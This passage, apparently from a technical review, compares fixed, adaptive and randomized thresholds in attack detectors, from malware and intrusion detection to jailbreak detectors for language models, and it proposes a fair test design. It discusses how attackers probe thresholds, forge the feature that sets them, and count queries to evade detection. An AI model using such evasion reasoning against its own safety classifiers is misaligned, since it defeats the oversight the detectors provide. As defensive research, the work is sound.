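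The main source of the gain does carry over to prompt detectors. Water demand measures the stakes, like the cost of a miss in the lowest-expected-cost rule, and an attacker can choose when to strike but can't change the demand. A prompt detector could benefit in the same way from a measure of how much harm an answer would do, provided that an attacker couldn't make a dangerous request look harmless.

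*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar game in which detector sensitivity varies by place. The operator of a city's traffic signals chooses a separate false positive rate for the detector at each junction. The attacker, who can compromise only a limited number of signals, takes those rates into account when choosing which ones to compromise.

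### Static and adaptive thresholds in a malware detector

In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi compare static and adaptive thresholds experimentally. Their system runs each file's features through a neural network ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measures how much the answers vary. If the answers vary by more than a threshold, the system extracts further features from the raw file and combines them with the original verdict. It also rounds the features more coarsely when the answers vary more. The adaptive version adjusts its thresholds as batches arrive, to balance the attacks it stops against the computing it uses. The table gives the results for both versions and for the same classifier without a defence.

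| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Computing, relative to no defence | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.3% | 1.00 | 91.4% |
| Static thresholds | 38.8% | 1.85 | 90.6% |
| Adaptive thresholds | 34.4% | 1.76 | 91.0% |

In Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's figures, static thresholds let more attacks succeed, used more computing and were slightly less accurate than adaptive ones, so on these numbers adaptation involved no trade-off. They nevertheless write that static thresholds gave a lower attack success rate but used more computing, which would mean that adaptation saves computing but weakens security.

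The figures favour adaptation, but there are reasons not to rely on them. The 4.4-point gap in success rate is hard to judge because Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report a standard deviation only for the adaptive version (1.6 percentage points over five runs). They also write that the system raises its thresholds under attack so that it extracts raw features more often, but in their algorithm a higher threshold makes extraction less frequent.

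More importantly, these thresholds control when the system does extra analysis, not when it flags a file. The comparison also leaves out how many queries an attack needs. Against the adaptive version, one query-only attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with an average of 2,847 queries, and another succeeded 18.7% of the time with 1,923. An attack that accounted for the defence's rounding and randomness succeeded 31.5% of the time with an average of 38 queries. Without the same measurements for the static version, we can't tell whether adaptation made any of these attacks need more queries.

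### Choosing the threshold at random

A defender can also draw the threshold at random. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) analyses this as a game in which the attacker chooses the strength of the attack. In its running example, the attacker guesses passwords on a server, and the strength is the number of guesses per second.

If the defender always flags anything above 10 guesses a second, an attacker who knows this makes exactly 10 and never sets off an alarm. Suppose the defender instead uses a threshold of 4 with probability q and a threshold of 10 the rest of the time, and that detection costs the attacker as much as 2 guesses a second are worth. Guessing at 10 has an expected value of

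10 · (1 − q) − 2q = 10 − 12q

Guessing at 4 is always safe and is worth 4, so a rational attacker chooses it once q, the probability of the low threshold, exceeds 0.5. If the penalty for detection is 6, because a blocked address is harder to replace, the defender needs the low threshold only 37.5% of the time.

Lisý and colleagues computed the best strategies for detectors from a real intrusion detection system. In their main examples, randomising the threshold led the attacker to choose an attack less than half as strong as the best fixed threshold would allow. On 34 other detectors, randomising lowered the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% (15% on average) when the attacker knew the probabilities before choosing. When both sides chose at the same time, the average reduction was 9%. The defender therefore does better by announcing the probabilities and keeping only the threshold drawn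 secret.

Here the attacker knows the odds and holds back because of them, whereas the noisy thresholds considered earlier worked by making the boundary harder to locate. This deterrent depends on the attacker having something to lose. In Lisý and colleagues' model, the attacker makes one choice and is penalized if it fails. Without a penalty, the password guesser could keep trying 10 guesses a second until the high threshold came up. A provider imposes such a penalty if it closes accounts after a flag, but not if it only refuses the prompt. A large enough penalty can make attacking not worthwhile at any strength. In one example with two thresholds, this happened when the penalty for detection was 5, on a scale where the strongest attack was worth about 10.

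The false positives would be a serious problem on a public service. In one solution, 54% of the time the defender used a threshold suited to attackers who do not adapt, but 13.5% of the time it used one that flags nearly 80% of harmless activity. That setting alone adds almost 11 percentage points to the average false positive rate. The model's defender minimises total cost and can accept more false alarms in exchange for weaker attacks, so the savings do not show what randomising would achieve at an equal false positive rate.

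The rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r is deterministic, so an attacker who can calculate r has no more reason to hold back than with a fixed threshold.

### When the score separates poorly

Changing the threshold rule can't give a detector information it lacks. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, measured this on a detector that learns the normal sequence of events on a computer and scores events by how improbable they are. No setting gave both an acceptable false positive rate and a useful detection margin. At a threshold of 2.435, the margin was 3.2, but the false positive rate was 3.75%. To bring that rate down to 1%, Luo had to raise the threshold to at least 8, which reduced the margin to 0.98. At a margin of about 1, attacks barely stand out from normal activity.

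Training the detector on more data worked better. At the same detection margin, increasing the training set from 87,000 events to 268,000 and then 436,000 cut the false positive rate from 3.75% to 1.75% and then 1.00%. The threshold result is a measurement on one dataset, though Luo describes it as a proof, and Luo built both the detector and the attacking program.

The score did far worse on its own against an attacking program that imitates normal activity. It caught 0.4% of the program's events and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. Flagging 2.4% of all events at random would have caught six times as many attack events. A score based on the timing of events caught 89.7% on its own, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. The two scores were measured at different false positive rates, but adjusting the first score's threshold could not plausibly close a gap of that size.

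A moving threshold can make a useless score s look useful if r is informative. Suppose s has the same distribution for attacks and harmless inputs, and the rule flags 30% of inputs with a high r but only 1% of inputs with a low r. If 10% of harmless inputs have a high r, the false positive rate is 0.1 · 30% + 0.9 · 1%, or 3.9%. If 60% of attacks have a high r, the detector catches 0.6 · 30% + 0.4 · 1%, or 18.4%. The difference comes entirely from r, so attackers who learn to keep r low get past the detector 99% of the time, while the false positive rate stays at 3.9%.

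### What a fair test would need

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017) proposes that designers empirically test a classifier's security, as well as its accuracy, while they are still designing it. To test a moving threshold this way, a designer would have to change only the threshold rule. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) distinguishes what a system learns from the operational decisions it makes with that knowledge. The designer should therefore keep the learned score s the same in every version and vary only the decision.

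Every version also needs the same false positive rate on the same harmless traffic. If a fixed threshold of 0.7 flags 1% of harmless prompts and the rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r flags 1.4%, the designer should raise the 0.9 until the moving threshold also flags 1%. Small differences matter because a slightly lower fixed threshold stopped most attacks in the earlier test on malicious PDF files. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 harmless prompts. The designer should also report the rate separately for inputs with low and high r.

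The attacker should know the complete rule and have the same budget of queries, compute, time and accounts against each version. The attack also has to be adapted to each version, so against a moving threshold it has to lower the combined score, not just s.

Comparing only a fixed threshold with a moving one would leave the cause of any difference unclear, so the test also needs versions in which the designer varies r.

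| Version | Value that sets the threshold | What the version isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | None | The performance of s alone |
| Moving threshold | r, measured on each input | The full effect of the rule |
| Constant r | The same r for every input | Accidental differences in the setup |
| Frozen r | r of the original harmful request, whatever the attacker changes later | What the attacker gains by steering r |
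| Shuffled r | r of another input, chosen at random | The effect of varying the threshold without using information about the input |

When r is held constant, the moving threshold becomes a fixed one, so the two should perform equally after calibration. If they don't, something other than the threshold has changed. Holding r constant also shows how the rule would perform if an attacker couldn't forge r. If evasion takes 5,000 queries with r held constant but 500 when the attacker can change it, the rule's strength depends almost entirely on preventing those changes.

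Shuffling keeps the same spread of thresholds but breaks the link between the threshold and the input. If the real r does no better than the shuffled one, the information in r isn't helping. Each harmful request should keep its shuffled value throughout the attack, because otherwise the attacker could resend the same text until it drew a lenient threshold. The attacker should also know that value, because hiding it would add a secret that the real rule does not contain.

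The designer also has to count failed attempts. Suppose attackers may use up to 1,000 queries on each request. Against the fixed threshold they succeed on 80% of requests, and each successful request takes 400 queries on average. Against the moving threshold they succeed on 20%, and each successful request takes 300. With the failures included, attackers use 650 queries per success against the fixed threshold and 4,300 against the moving one. The moving threshold seems easier to beat only if the failures are left out. Testing each version on about 200 harmful requests would be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 20% to 10% fairly reliably.

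None of the studies of language-model safeguards cited so far includes such a test. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they built their cluster-based detector both with a single threshold and with separate constants for each cluster. Running their jailbreak attack on both versions at the same false positive rate, with an attacker who also targets the detector's score, would provide the comparison.
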